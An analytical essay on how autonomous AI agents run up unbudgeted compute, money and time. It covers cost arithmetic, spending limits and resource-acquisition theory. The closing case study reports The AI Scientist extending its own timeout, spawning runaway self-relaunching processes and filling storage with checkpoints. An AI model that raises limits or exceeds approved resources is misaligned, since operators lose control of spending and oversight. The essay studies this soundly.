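# Unbudgeted consumption of compute, money and time by autonomous agents

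## How an autonomous agent runs up costs

An autonomous agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again, without a person approving each step. People use agents to write software, search the web, run experiments and manage cloud servers. This work takes time and money. The model's provider charges for the text that goes in and comes out, other services charge for the agent's requests, and rented machines cost money by the hour.

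Unbudgeted consumption is the use of compute, money or time that the operator neither set aside nor approved for the task. Agents have extended their own time limits, repeated paid requests for hours, started further agents and bought far more cloud capacity than the task needed. This matters because of the bills, and because it bears on a prediction by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system optimising an objective with some variables missing will often push those variables to extreme values. An agent's instructions often omit compute, money and time, so these seem like natural places to test the prediction. But agents may overspend simply because they do not take cost into account. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing where the costs arise and how much of them the agent can see.

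### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a short description of the working environment and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool request.

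Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives a small example in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent takes four turns, each of which is one call to the model. On the first turn, it runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the faulty file and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it tells the user in one sentence that the tests now pass.

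An agent's loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool request, regardless of cost. If the operator has set no limit, only a crash or a person stepping in can end it sooner. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but notes that a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, a tutorial for developers who use Anthropic's hosted agents, that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost".

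### Why long runs cost so much more than short ones

Providers bill model use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have different prices. In the loop that Bolin describes, the provider keeps no record of the conversation between calls, so the program has to send the entire history every time. The provider therefore charges for the agent's first step again, as input, on every later call.

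The sum is easy to work out. Suppose the starting context is c tokens and each turn adds d tokens of tool output and model text. Turn 1 reads c tokens, turn 2 reads c + d, and turn k reads c + (k − 1)d. Over n turns the input comes to

n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

When an agent rereads its whole context on every turn, the amount it rereads from earlier turns grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, then over 50 turns the agent reads 500,000 tokens of starting context and 2.45 million tokens of added material, or 2.95 million in total. Over 200 turns it reads 2 million and 39.8 million, or 41.8 million in total. At an illustrative $5 per million input tokens, the short run costs $14.75 and the long one $209, before any charge for output, so four times as many turns cost about fourteen times as much.

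Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, examined 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at the software company JetBrains. Most of the tokens were earlier context being sent again, and the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software issues and found that an agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

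Prompt caching takes much of the sting out. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt, and if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, it reuses the stored work and charges less. The price table in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* puts Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million ordinary input tokens, $6.25 for tokens written to the cache and $0.50 for tokens read from it. If the cache works on every turn of the example, the program writes each token once and reads it cheaply from then on:

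| | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2.95 million | 41.8 million |
| Cost without caching | $14.75 | $209 |
| Cost with caching on every turn | about $2.10 | about $23.25 |

Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of sampling the model linear in the length of the conversation instead of quadratic. This is true of the computation, but the provider still charges for every cached token on every turn, so the charge for those tokens still grows quadratically, at a tenth of the uncached price. The long run in the table still costs eleven times as much as the short one. When Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though Anthropic charges fifty times as much for an output token of that model as for a cached one.

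The savings seem reliable when caching is set up correctly. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured 500 agent sessions and found significant cost reductions for all four models it tested, from three providers. But there are enough ways to lose the savings that *Silent and Costly* (2026) is entirely about faulty caching in agents. By default, Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes from the start of the request that last used it, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a test suite returns to an empty cache. On turn 200 of the example, when the context is 408,000 tokens long, that one call costs $2.55 instead of about 22 cents. A worse mistake is to put something that changes on every call, such as the time of day, near the start of the prompt. The cached text then never matches the new prompt, the program pays the higher write price throughout, and the 200-turn run costs $261, more than it would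 with no caching.

Compaction also reduces costs. When the history approaches the most the model can take in, both Codex and Anthropic's software replace the older part with a summary and continue. If the 200 turns ran as four stretches of 50, each starting again from 10,000 tokens, the model would read 11.8 million tokens instead of 41.8 million (ignoring the tokens used in summarizing). Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive the summary, so a request in the first message to keep costs down could be lost.

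This arithmetic takes n as given, but the operator usually does not choose n. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem. The most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and thirty times as much in extreme cases. The expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same file, and they were not noticeably more successful than runs of middling cost. The operator's wording of the task also affects cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cutting a full specification down to a plain prose description raised the number of turns to success by 16.4% and token spend by 29.7%. Spend rose faster than turns, as the formula would predict.

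### Spending inside the model and outside it

An agent can use up more than tokens. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an internal budget, the model's own computation, from an external budget, the money, time and stock that the agent's actions commit. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent orders goods for a simulated warehouse over 24 weeks, and its external budget consists of dollars, weeks and storage space. The agent has to make trade-offs between these, since holding more stock brings in revenue but fills the warehouse.

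For a coding or research agent the external side looks roughly like this:

- Paid tools. Any call to a metered API, an interface that charges for each request or token, adds to a bill that the model's provider may know nothing about.
- Child processes. Codex has a tool that starts new processes on the user's machine, and these go on using processor time and memory while the model waits, or after it has moved on.
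- Rented machines. An agent with cloud credentials can order servers, and the charges run until somebody switches them off.
- Elapsed time. The user is waiting, the rented machines are billing by the hour and the cache is expiring.

The cost of a sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, is hard to classify as either an action cost or a token cost. Starting a sub-agent is an action, but the sub-agent uses mostly tokens.

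Internal spending builds up turn by turn, whereas a single command can start a large external expense. The agent in the example above needs 200 turns to spend $209. A command that rents a server takes only a few dozen tokens, whatever the server's size. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* mentions an agent whose rented machines produced a charge of $6,531 in about a day. Its token use probably would not have looked alarming.

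### Hard limits and advisory limits

A hard limit stops the spending when the agent reaches it. Anthropic's agent software has optional limits on turns and dollars. In the test-fixing example, a limit of two turns would have ended the run before the agent edited anything. The dollar limit includes spending by sub-agents. When the total reaches the limit, the software starts no new sub-agents and stops those still running in the background. Strands Agents, another framework for building agents, has similar limits on turns, total tokens and output tokens.

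An agent can slightly exceed even a hard spending limit, because the software can calculate a response's cost only after the response arrives. Avilla shows this with an agent that was told to keep researching a market until it was confident its report was complete, with a cap of ten cents. It stopped at twelve cents, after making eleven tool calls and writing nothing. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed, made dozens more searches, wrote the report and finished at $1.83. A more important limitation is that the cap counts only the cost of model tokens. With cloud credentials, the same agent could have rented a large number of servers while staying under its $5 cap.

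An advisory limit sets a figure or triggers a warning but doesn't stop the spending. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one in which the developer sets a number of tokens for the whole task and the model receives a countdown. The model may exceed the budget if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. Anthropic calls this a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The ordinary cap on output tokens is enforced, but it applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the number of requests. Alerts on a cloud account are also advisory, and the billing data they use can be a day old.

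Whether a limit is hard also depends on who can change it. The Codex tool for running commands has a timeout setting, and the model chooses its value. This is sensible because some commands need longer than others, but it means the timeout doesn't prevent the agent from giving a command more time.

### What the agent can see of the bill

The model usually has very little information about what a run is costing. The provider reports token use with every response to the program that runs the loop, and Anthropic's software reports the total cost to the operator's program when the run is over. The model receives these figures only if somebody puts them in the prompt. In the prompt that Bolin prints, the description of the environment gives the current folder and the name of the user's shell, but no price or running total.

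An agent can look up some of this information. With a shell it can read the clock, and with cloud credentials it may be able to check prices or past charges, though doing so takes a turn and the charges may be out of date. It may also find out about a limit by hitting it. In Anthropic's software, an attempt to start a sub-agent after the money has run out fails with the message "Budget limit reached".

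The countdown in Anthropic's task budgets is the clearest exception, though the developer has to switch it on. It counts each token once, when the model first produces or reads it, and ignores the re-sending of old context, so it doesn't track the bill. Over the 200-turn run above, it would fall by about 400,000 tokens while the operator paid, at one rate or another, for 41.8 million tokens of input. The countdown would show how much work the agent had done but understate how much it had read by a factor of about a hundred.

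Often nobody has shown an overspending agent the cost, so overspending does not necessarily mean that the agent saw the cost and disregarded it. Researchers have tested how well agents judge their spending when asked.

### Stolen keys and expensive tastes

Two other things produce shocking AI bills, and neither is evidence about how agents behave.

The first is theft, where outsiders run up the bill with stolen access keys. InfoQ reports on a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month and then was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on Haiku, the cheapest current Claude model, and expected a bill under $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, where Amazon had enabled all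 models by default since 2025. InfoQ discusses this case together with the agent that rented the servers. Both show weak billing controls, but the theft isn't an example of an agent overspending, because the agency's chatbot didn't cause the charge and the thieves knew what they were spending. The same is true of the larger case in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lost control of a key for three weeks and said that outsiders had used it, not the agents in its own evaluations.

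The second is people deciding to spend. Anthropic charges ten times as much per input token for Claude Fable 5.1 as for Haiku 4.5, and the user normally chooses between them. Companies have also encouraged heavy use. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Salesforce set its engineers minimum monthly spending targets, and Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. At JetBrains, which had no such target, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over five weeks as one at the 10th. A company can go far over budget in this way even if no agent does more than its user asked.

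Spending that is only partly approved is harder to judge. Someone who picks the most expensive model, types an open-ended request and sets no cap has approved some spending, but not a particular amount. It seems fair to attribute the price per token to that person. The number of turns and anything the agent rents along the way are the agent's doing.

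## What the prediction about unconstrained variables says about resources

The prediction comes from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short reply to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier had argued on Edge.org that fears of machines taking over the world re-create old religious ideas. Russell answered that the real worry is machines that are very good at making decisions. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people who care about one of those variables may strongly dislike the result. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas. He also expected any sufficiently capable system to acquire physical and computational resources, because they would help with its assigned task.

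Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug but doesn't mention other variables, such as the tokens the model reads and writes, the dollars in the cloud account and the hours that pass. If the agent optimises the quality of the fix and gives no weight to money, it will spend another dollar for even a tiny improvement. It will keep spending until the money runs out or stops helping.

The prediction applies only if the resource is connected to the objective. The request doesn't mention the colour of the server's casing either, but no colour makes the fix any better, so nothing pushes it towards an extreme. The system also has to be optimising, so the prediction doesn't cover a program that runs up the same bill by doing the task badly and wasting money.

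### Modest targets and uncertainty

The prediction may not hold when the target is modest. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with an AI that builds widgets and can choose among five policies. Building them the conventional way yields 10 widgets, building them efficiently 15, inventing new methods 30, dominating the world's widget industry 10,000, and taking over the world an astronomical number. An AI with the goal of making as many widgets as possible would take over the world, but one with the goal of making exactly 15 can build them efficiently and leave everything else alone. Most requests to agents are more like the request for 15 widgets. For example, a user may ask an agent to make a limited number of failing tests pass.

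Armstrong then shows how uncertainty can bring the problem back. Suppose the AI's utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so it loses more the further it lands from 15 in either direction. Machines break and deliveries arrive late, so v is partly random. Averaged over that randomness, the AI's expected utility is

−(E[v] − 15)² − var(v).

Sensible production brings the first term to zero. The second term is the variance of v, and the AI can always do a little better by shrinking it, for instance by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. Although making fifteen widgets is ordinary, a variance of almost zero is very unusual, and reaching it could take a lot of control over the rest of the world.

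For a software agent, the natural counterpart is checking. Suppose an agent measures how fast a program runs by averaging n independent timings. If a single timing has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n, so every additional timing makes the estimate more precise. If machine time is free and the agent's objective rewards precision, the agent always has a reason to run another timing.

How far this applies depends on whether the objective always leaves something to gain, as a squared penalty does, or can be fully met, as with a test suite that reliably returns "pass". Open-ended requests fall somewhere in between. Avilla's market-research agent was given one but finished well below its $5 cap. Uncertainty can give an optimiser a reason to use unlimited resources on a modest task, but a given agent may not act on that reason.

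### Money left in the account

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of the prediction. Their model describes the world by L attributes, and a person would like more of each. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C rises with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, bᵢ. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes and rises with each of those J. According to Theorem 1, if the robot's optimisation converges to some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum value in that state.

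To prove this, suppose the robot settles in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly makes room to raise one of the attributes in the proxy, because C rises with every attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the robot can't have settled in the old state.

Suppose the omitted attribute is the money left in the operator's account. The operator would like to have more of it, but the agent can spend it to improve the work. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the agent will spend until the account reaches its lowest possible balance. That is zero for a prepaid account, or the most debt the provider allows for an account billed afterwards.

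Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender in which the squares of four attributes can add up to at most 100. A version with two attributes is enough here. Let q be the quality of the work and m the money left, neither of them below zero, with q² + m² ≤ 100, and let the operator value the sum q + m. The agent starts with all of the money and no work done:

| Quality of work (q) | Money left (m) | Value to the operator (q + m) |
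|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best stopping point is between the two middle rows, where q and m are both about 7.1. An agent whose objective contains only q continues to the last row, which leaves the operator exactly as well off as before the run. The last two units of quality cost six units of money. The recommender in the paper follows the same pattern, with total utility rising, levelling off, then falling.

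An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a bad outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result of Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". An operator who puts $20 in a prepaid account for a job worth more than $20 may be happy for the agent to spend all of it. The damage depends on how low the floor is. Their Theorem 2 applies, roughly, when no gain in other attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in one. Then, for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy takes the person below that level. A hard limit on spending helps because it raises the floor.

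The model's assumptions are strong for today's agents. Its robot eventually comes as close as possible to the best achievable proxy score, whereas an agent's loop can end long before the work is as good as it could be. The theorem also requires every dollar to buy some improvement in the proxy score. If the proxy is the number of passing tests, it can't rise once they all pass, and the proof no longer works. The proxy also has to stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who updates the proxy as the robot goes along can end up better off, and a user who watches the agent and types "that's good enough" is doing something similar.

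### What happens at a price of zero

Write r for the amount of an unpriced resource that an agent uses, meaning a resource whose use doesn't count against it in its instructions or its training reward. What an optimiser does with r depends on how the chance of success changes as r grows:

- If the chance of success always rises with r, however slowly, the optimiser uses as much as it can get. Its use goes to whatever bound the outside world sets.
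- If the chance of success rises and then becomes completely flat, the optimiser is indifferent to any use beyond that point. It might stop there or use a thousand times more, and the prediction doesn't settle which.
- If the chance of success peaks and then falls, use stops at the peak even though the resource is free. A crowd of sub-agents that overwrite one another's files would be an example.

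So a missing price leads to extreme use only where more keeps helping. A price changes this, and it's worth working out by how much. Suppose that success is worth B dollars to the operator, each hour of running costs λ dollars, and the chance of success after r hours is 1 − e^(−r/τ). The constant τ sets how quickly the work pays off. After τ hours the chance is 63%, and after 3τ hours it is 95%. The operator's expected gain is

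B(1 − e^(−r/τ)) − λr.

A little more running time adds value at the rate (B/τ)e^(−r/τ) and cost at the rate λ. The marginal value shrinks as r grows, so the agent should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens at

r* = τ·ln(B/(λτ)).

If λτ is as large as B or larger, the agent shouldn't start at all. With B = $100 and τ = 2 hours:

| Price per hour | Best running time (r*) | Chance of success | Total cost |
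|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 hours | none | $0 |
| $5 | 4.6 hours | 90% | $23.03 |
| $0.50 | 9.2 hours | 99% | $4.61 |
| $0.05 | 13.8 hours | 99.9% | $0.69 |
| $0 | no stopping point | approaches 100% | $0 |

Every tenfold cut in price adds 4.6 hours to the best running time, and a hundredfold cut, from $5 to five cents, only triples it. At a price of zero there is no best running time, and only an outside limit stops the agent, such as a timeout, an empty account or a person.

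If an hour costs the operator $5 but the agent acts as if it cost five cents, the agent runs for 13.8 hours and the bill is $69. The operator's expected gain is then about $31, instead of the $67 it would be if the agent used the real price. At 20 hours the operator roughly breaks even, and a full week would cost $840 for a job worth $100. In this model, the agent would choose to run for a week only if it acted as if an hour cost less than 10⁻³⁴ dollars. An agent that gives cost too little weight therefore overspends by a moderate factor here, and the bill becomes extreme only when that weight is practically zero.

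This assumes that the agent estimates everything else correctly. The formula suits a resource that the agent has to commit in advance, such as servers for a job whose result it won't see until the end. Many agents can see whether they have succeeded, and they decide after each failure whether to try again. In the example, work produces value at a rate of $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour, so trying again would always be worthwhile if the chance of success in the next hour never changed, but real tasks are sometimes impossible.

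Suppose there is a 50% chance that the task is impossible. Each failed hour raises that chance, and a sensible agent gives up when the chance that the task is possible has dropped to λτ/B, which at $5 an hour is 10% and is reached after 4.4 hours of failure. An agent that never revises its estimate, and so treats the two-hundredth attempt as no less promising than the first, will never give up, even though it counts the full $5 for every hour. A runaway bill can therefore come from a bad estimate of marginal value as well as from a missing price.

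### Acquiring resources and using them well

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued earlier that goal-seeking systems will gather resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" to mean tendencies that appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasons that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore develops subgoals of getting more of both, which in his account lead it to break into computers and rob banks. An agent that buys too much cloud capacity looks like a mild case of the same behavior.

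But Omohundro also gives his systems a drive towards efficiency. He expects them to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count towards expected utility. They follow what he calls the resource balance principle, which says that the marginal contribution of a resource should be equal across all the parts of a system that use it. If another hour of computing would help the chess robot's opening play more than its endgame, it should move hours from the endgame to the opening until the difference disappears. An agent that rents fifty servers and runs its tests slowly on one while the other forty-nine sit idle violates this principle badly.

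Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that a system is open to exploitation if it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in circles, wasting time and energy. He expects a self-improving AI to remove such faults from itself if doing so doesn't take too many resources. An agent that sends the same failing request all night is more like the traveller than the chess robot, because it uses up resources and gains nothing.

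The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related idea called infrastructure profusion. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains it as an AI building a disproportionately large infrastructure to reach a simple goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into a computer.

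Bostrom doesn't think the problem can be fixed by asking an agent for a limited amount of something, and his reason is close to Armstrong's. A sensible agent never becomes completely certain that it has reached its goal, so it always sees some value in making more or checking again. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it still prefers becoming slightly more certain that there are ten to doing nothing.

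Elsewhere Bostrom adds the condition that extra checking must have no relevant cost to the agent. Even a small cost can limit the checking. Suppose a finished job is worth $100, has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each check costs ten cents and halves the remaining chance of error. The first check is worth $5, the sixth about 16 cents and the seventh about 8 cents, so the agent should stop after six checks, having spent 60 cents. If checks are free, it never has a reason to stop.

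*Superintelligence 12* also suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make big investments in infrastructure less valuable. Most jobs that people now give to agents have both features. An agent that has to fix a bug this afternoon gains little from building a data centre first. Danaher admits in the IEET summary that he doesn't know what to make of Bostrom's replies, which depend on so many remote possibilities.

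Pure waste is weak evidence for Omohundro's or Bostrom's account, because both describe systems that gather resources to help with a goal. Such systems would be expected to use resources heavily and accomplish something with them. They might still leave servers idle, since an optimiser has no reason to switch off extra servers that are free, even if they no longer help. It might also keep spare machines as insurance against failure, as in Armstrong's variance argument. But a careless agent leaves servers idle too, and carelessness is the simpler explanation. An agent that got more of a resource, used it to improve its results and then sought still more would be better evidence.

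### Three explanations for the same bill

Russell's prediction is about agents whose objectives leave something out. If an investigation finds that an agent gave no weight to the resources it was using, the prediction's premise is true. The investigation would still need to determine whether the agent used more resources because using more helped, which is the **unpriced resource** explanation.

Cost awareness also involves seeing what is being spent and estimating what is still to be spent, and an agent can give cost a sensible weight yet fail at either. Agents often have no cost figures, and one that has them may still badly misjudge how much work is left. This explanation, **misjudged cost**, is a real alternative to the prediction because the agent's objective includes cost and the mistake is in its information or forecasts.

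An agent that can't see what it spends behaves much like one that gives money no weight. Showing the agent its spending should help to tell the two apart, but even an agent that gives money no weight will be careful with a budget that might run out, because running out would hurt the task. Given $5 and three subtasks, it would divide the money according to the resource balance principle and spend all of it, as long as more spending helped. An agent that gives weight to the operator's money would stop earlier and leave some unspent. In experiments that vary an agent's budget, the amount left over is therefore better evidence of whether the agent gives weight to the operator's money than how carefully it divided the budget.

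The remaining explanation is **assumed permission**, in which the agent takes being able to use a resource as a sign that the operator has approved its use. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) offers a way to think about this, although it discusses reward functions rather than cloud accounts. It compares an AI's reward function to a contract that doesn't cover every situation. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends the seller to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten. In contracts between people, law and culture fill such gaps with implied terms.

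Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in reward functions are equally routine, and for many of the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, writing everything down takes effort, and some things are hard to observe or verify. These reasons also apply to budgets. An operator may not imagine that an agent will rent servers, may not bother to set a price for every resource, and may see the charges only after a delay.

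An employee with a company credit card fills the gap with implied terms. The card is for work, spending should be in proportion to the job, and the employee should ask before spending on anything unusual. Hardly anyone treats the credit limit as the budget for the next task. An agent may instead treat whatever its credentials allow as approved. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into building AI that fills gaps the way people do, which suggests that one shouldn't take this ability for granted.

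An agent that assumes permission can weigh costs correctly and still overspend, because it misjudges how much the operator would be willing to pay. Suppose it infers from its generous access that the job in the earlier example is worth $10,000 instead of $100. At the true price of $5 an hour, the formula again gives a best running time of 13.8 hours. The agent would run equally long if it valued the job correctly but counted an hour as five cents, because only the ratio of B to λ matters. The operator can't distinguish these two mistakes by the length of the run, but could do so by telling the agent how much it may spend.

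More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. It might give no weight to the resources it uses and also assume that it has permission. But the explanations imply different behavior when something about the task changes. The table below assumes that extra resources help at least a little with the task, and that training rewards success without penalizing use of the resource. The effect in the last row might appear as growth in the length of a model's output during such training.

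| What changes | Unpriced resource | Misjudged cost | Assumed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator loosens a limit | Use rises towards the new limit | Use changes little, unless the old limit was what ended the run | Use may rise, because the agent takes the new limit as an allowance |
| The agent can see the running cost | No change, unless the money could run out before the task is done | Spending becomes more sensible if the agent only lacked the figures; less so if it forecasts badly | Little change until somebody states how much the agent may spend |
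| A cheaper route to the same result exists | The agent has no reason to prefer it, unless the savings can go back into the task | The agent takes it if it recognises that the route is cheaper | The agent usually takes it, since permission to spend is no reason to spend |
| The agent reaches a limit | It looks for a way past the limit | It stops unprepared, perhaps with the work unfinished | It stops or asks, but may raise the limit itself if its access allows that |
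| Training continues | Use grows wherever more of the resource raises the reward | No steady trend in use; cost estimates improve only if that helps the agent succeed | No steady trend, unless training rewards or punishes going beyond what the operator approved |

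## The AI Scientist and its time limit

In 2024, researchers testing The AI Scientist, an autonomous agent, limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment ran over, the agent edited the code to allow four hours. In other runs, it wrote a script that repeatedly restarted itself, and it filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved copies of a model. The costs were probably small, but people began to argue about whether AI systems had started to seek resources. Enough of the code and prompts is public to check some of the claims.

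The agent was The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in August 2024 with researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It does machine learning research without human help, from the idea to the finished paper, for about $15 per paper.

### How the system ran an experiment

Each project in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a template, a small piece of working code that trains a simple model. One template trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes an idea, changes the template to test it, writes up the results and reviews its own paper.

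Aider, an open-source coding assistant that uses a language model to edit files, plans up to five experiments and edits a script named experiment.py. A surrounding program runs the script and sends Aider the results. If the script crashes or takes longer than 7,200 seconds, the program sends Aider the error and prompts it to fix the script, with up to four attempts per experiment.

The two-hour limit applied to each attempt, so a project with five experiments and four attempts at each could use 40 hours of machine time without breaking it.

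The prompt for this stage, which Lu and colleagues print in an appendix, gives the agent a maximum number of runs and says it doesn't have to use them all, but doesn't mention time. The agent learned of the time limit by hitting it, and the timeout was reported to it in the same way as a crash, as something to fix.

### The three events

Lu and colleagues write that "in some cases", when experiments exceeded the time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit "arbitrarily" instead of making the code faster. The one timeout edit that Sakana published only doubled the limit, from two hours to four, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior. Sakana's screenshots show the agent's reasoning, which a reader transcribed in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about the case, *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024).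 The agent noted that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts".

In another run, the agent added a system call to experiment.py that launched experiment.py again. Its stated reason was that "this will ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes". But each new copy of the script contained the same call and launched another copy. Such a call normally waits for the process it started to finish, so no copy can finish and they all stay in memory. Lu and colleagues report that the number of processes grew uncontrollably until a person had to intervene. The timeout may not have helped, because stopping the first process doesn't necessarily stop the ones it launched.

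The paper describes the storage event in one sentence. The agent edited the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, at every update step. At 100 megabytes per checkpoint, 10,000 steps would fill a terabyte. Sakana showed the code for the other two edits but not for this one, and nothing indicates why the agent saved so many checkpoints.

Sakana AI described the relaunch and the timeout under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". The system produced hundreds of papers in a week, and the company writes only that the system "occasionally" did such things, so it's hard to say how common they were.

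### The alarmed reading

Mowshowitz objected to the word "bloopers". He read the relaunch as the AI creating new instances of itself, the checkpoints as it taking arbitrarily large resources, and the timeout edit as it deliberately removing a restriction on its compute. He summed up what the AI did to write a science paper as "more compute, more storage, more copies of itself".

This is a claim about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will all seek resources, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Nobody had asked The AI Scientist to seek more computing time, and it seemed to do so because more time would help it finish an experiment. Mowshowitz agreed that the events were harmless. He called them textbook toy examples that foreshadow real problems, and was glad to have them before the problems became serious.

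Some of the reactions he collected were more careful. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies risks from future technology, thought the behavior resembled that of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s. But Sandberg wrote that whether the timeout edit was a case of instrumental convergence depends a lot on how well the system understood what it was doing.

### What the code and prompts contain

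The commenter nostalgebraist reviewed the code and prompts that Sakana had released. His account, in the discussion under *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, makes the incident seem much less dramatic.

He found no instruction in the prompts or code comments against changing the timeout, or even any indication that the timeout was different from any other line of code. The prompt printed in the paper supports his finding.

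He also disputed which code the agent had changed. Sakana had written that the system modified "its own execution script", which sounds as if the agent had rewritten the program that controlled it. In the released version, that program is a separate file, and as far as he could tell the agent can't edit it. The screenshot shows an edit to experiment.py, the file the agent was supposed to edit. The edit changes a check that compares the current time with a stored starting time. Press coverage was also unclear about which code was involved. In the version of Ars Technica's report that Slashdot relayed, the system modifies "its own code", while in NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) it attempts to modify its experiment code.

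nostalgebraist blamed the prompt for the relaunch. The prompt includes the statement that after each change "we will run the command" that starts experiment.py, followed by an instruction in capitals, "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The instruction means that the edited script has to work when the surrounding program starts it with that command, but a model could easily take it to mean that the edit should contain the command. The agent's stated reason for the change was that it would start the next experiment automatically, which fits this misreading well.

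He thought the checkpoints were simply "the AI being dumb", a waste of time and storage that helped with nothing.

The screenshots match none of the experiment logs that Sakana released. The released templates have timing code like that in the screenshot but no timeout, so nostalgebraist inferred that the agent had been working with an earlier version in which the timeout was inside the experiment. He couldn't establish whether that version included a comment telling the agent to leave the limit alone. He asked Sakana for clarification on the project's GitHub page.

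It is also unclear whether the edit worked. If the timeout existed only inside experiment.py, changing it would have given the agent four hours. If the surrounding program also enforced a two-hour limit, the edit would have had no effect. Sakana and Lu et al. both write that the agent "tried" or "attempted" to extend the limit, which fits either possibility.

The later retelling by Dharna and colleagues doesn't settle these questions, although two of its authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also worked on the original system. It repeats the phrase about the execution script and doesn't address the objection about the prompt. It also describes the agent as working in "a controlled sandbox", meaning an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, whereas the 2024 paper reports "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 description seems more reliable, because its authors wrote it close to the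 events and had no reason to understate their precautions. It's also hard to see how an agent in a well-controlled sandbox could use up a terabyte of storage or keep starting processes until somebody intervened.

### Does the motive matter?

Another commenter under Mowshowitz's post compared the agent to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass by raising its timeout. Such an engineer isn't being deceptive but has misunderstood what the test is for. The commenter added that the motive doesn't matter much, because if an AI treats a barrier set by humans as an obstacle to a passing result, the behavior is misaligned whether or not the AI understands the situation.

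This is correct about the damage. Two extra hours of machine time cost the same whatever the reason, and the operator can no longer rely on the limit.

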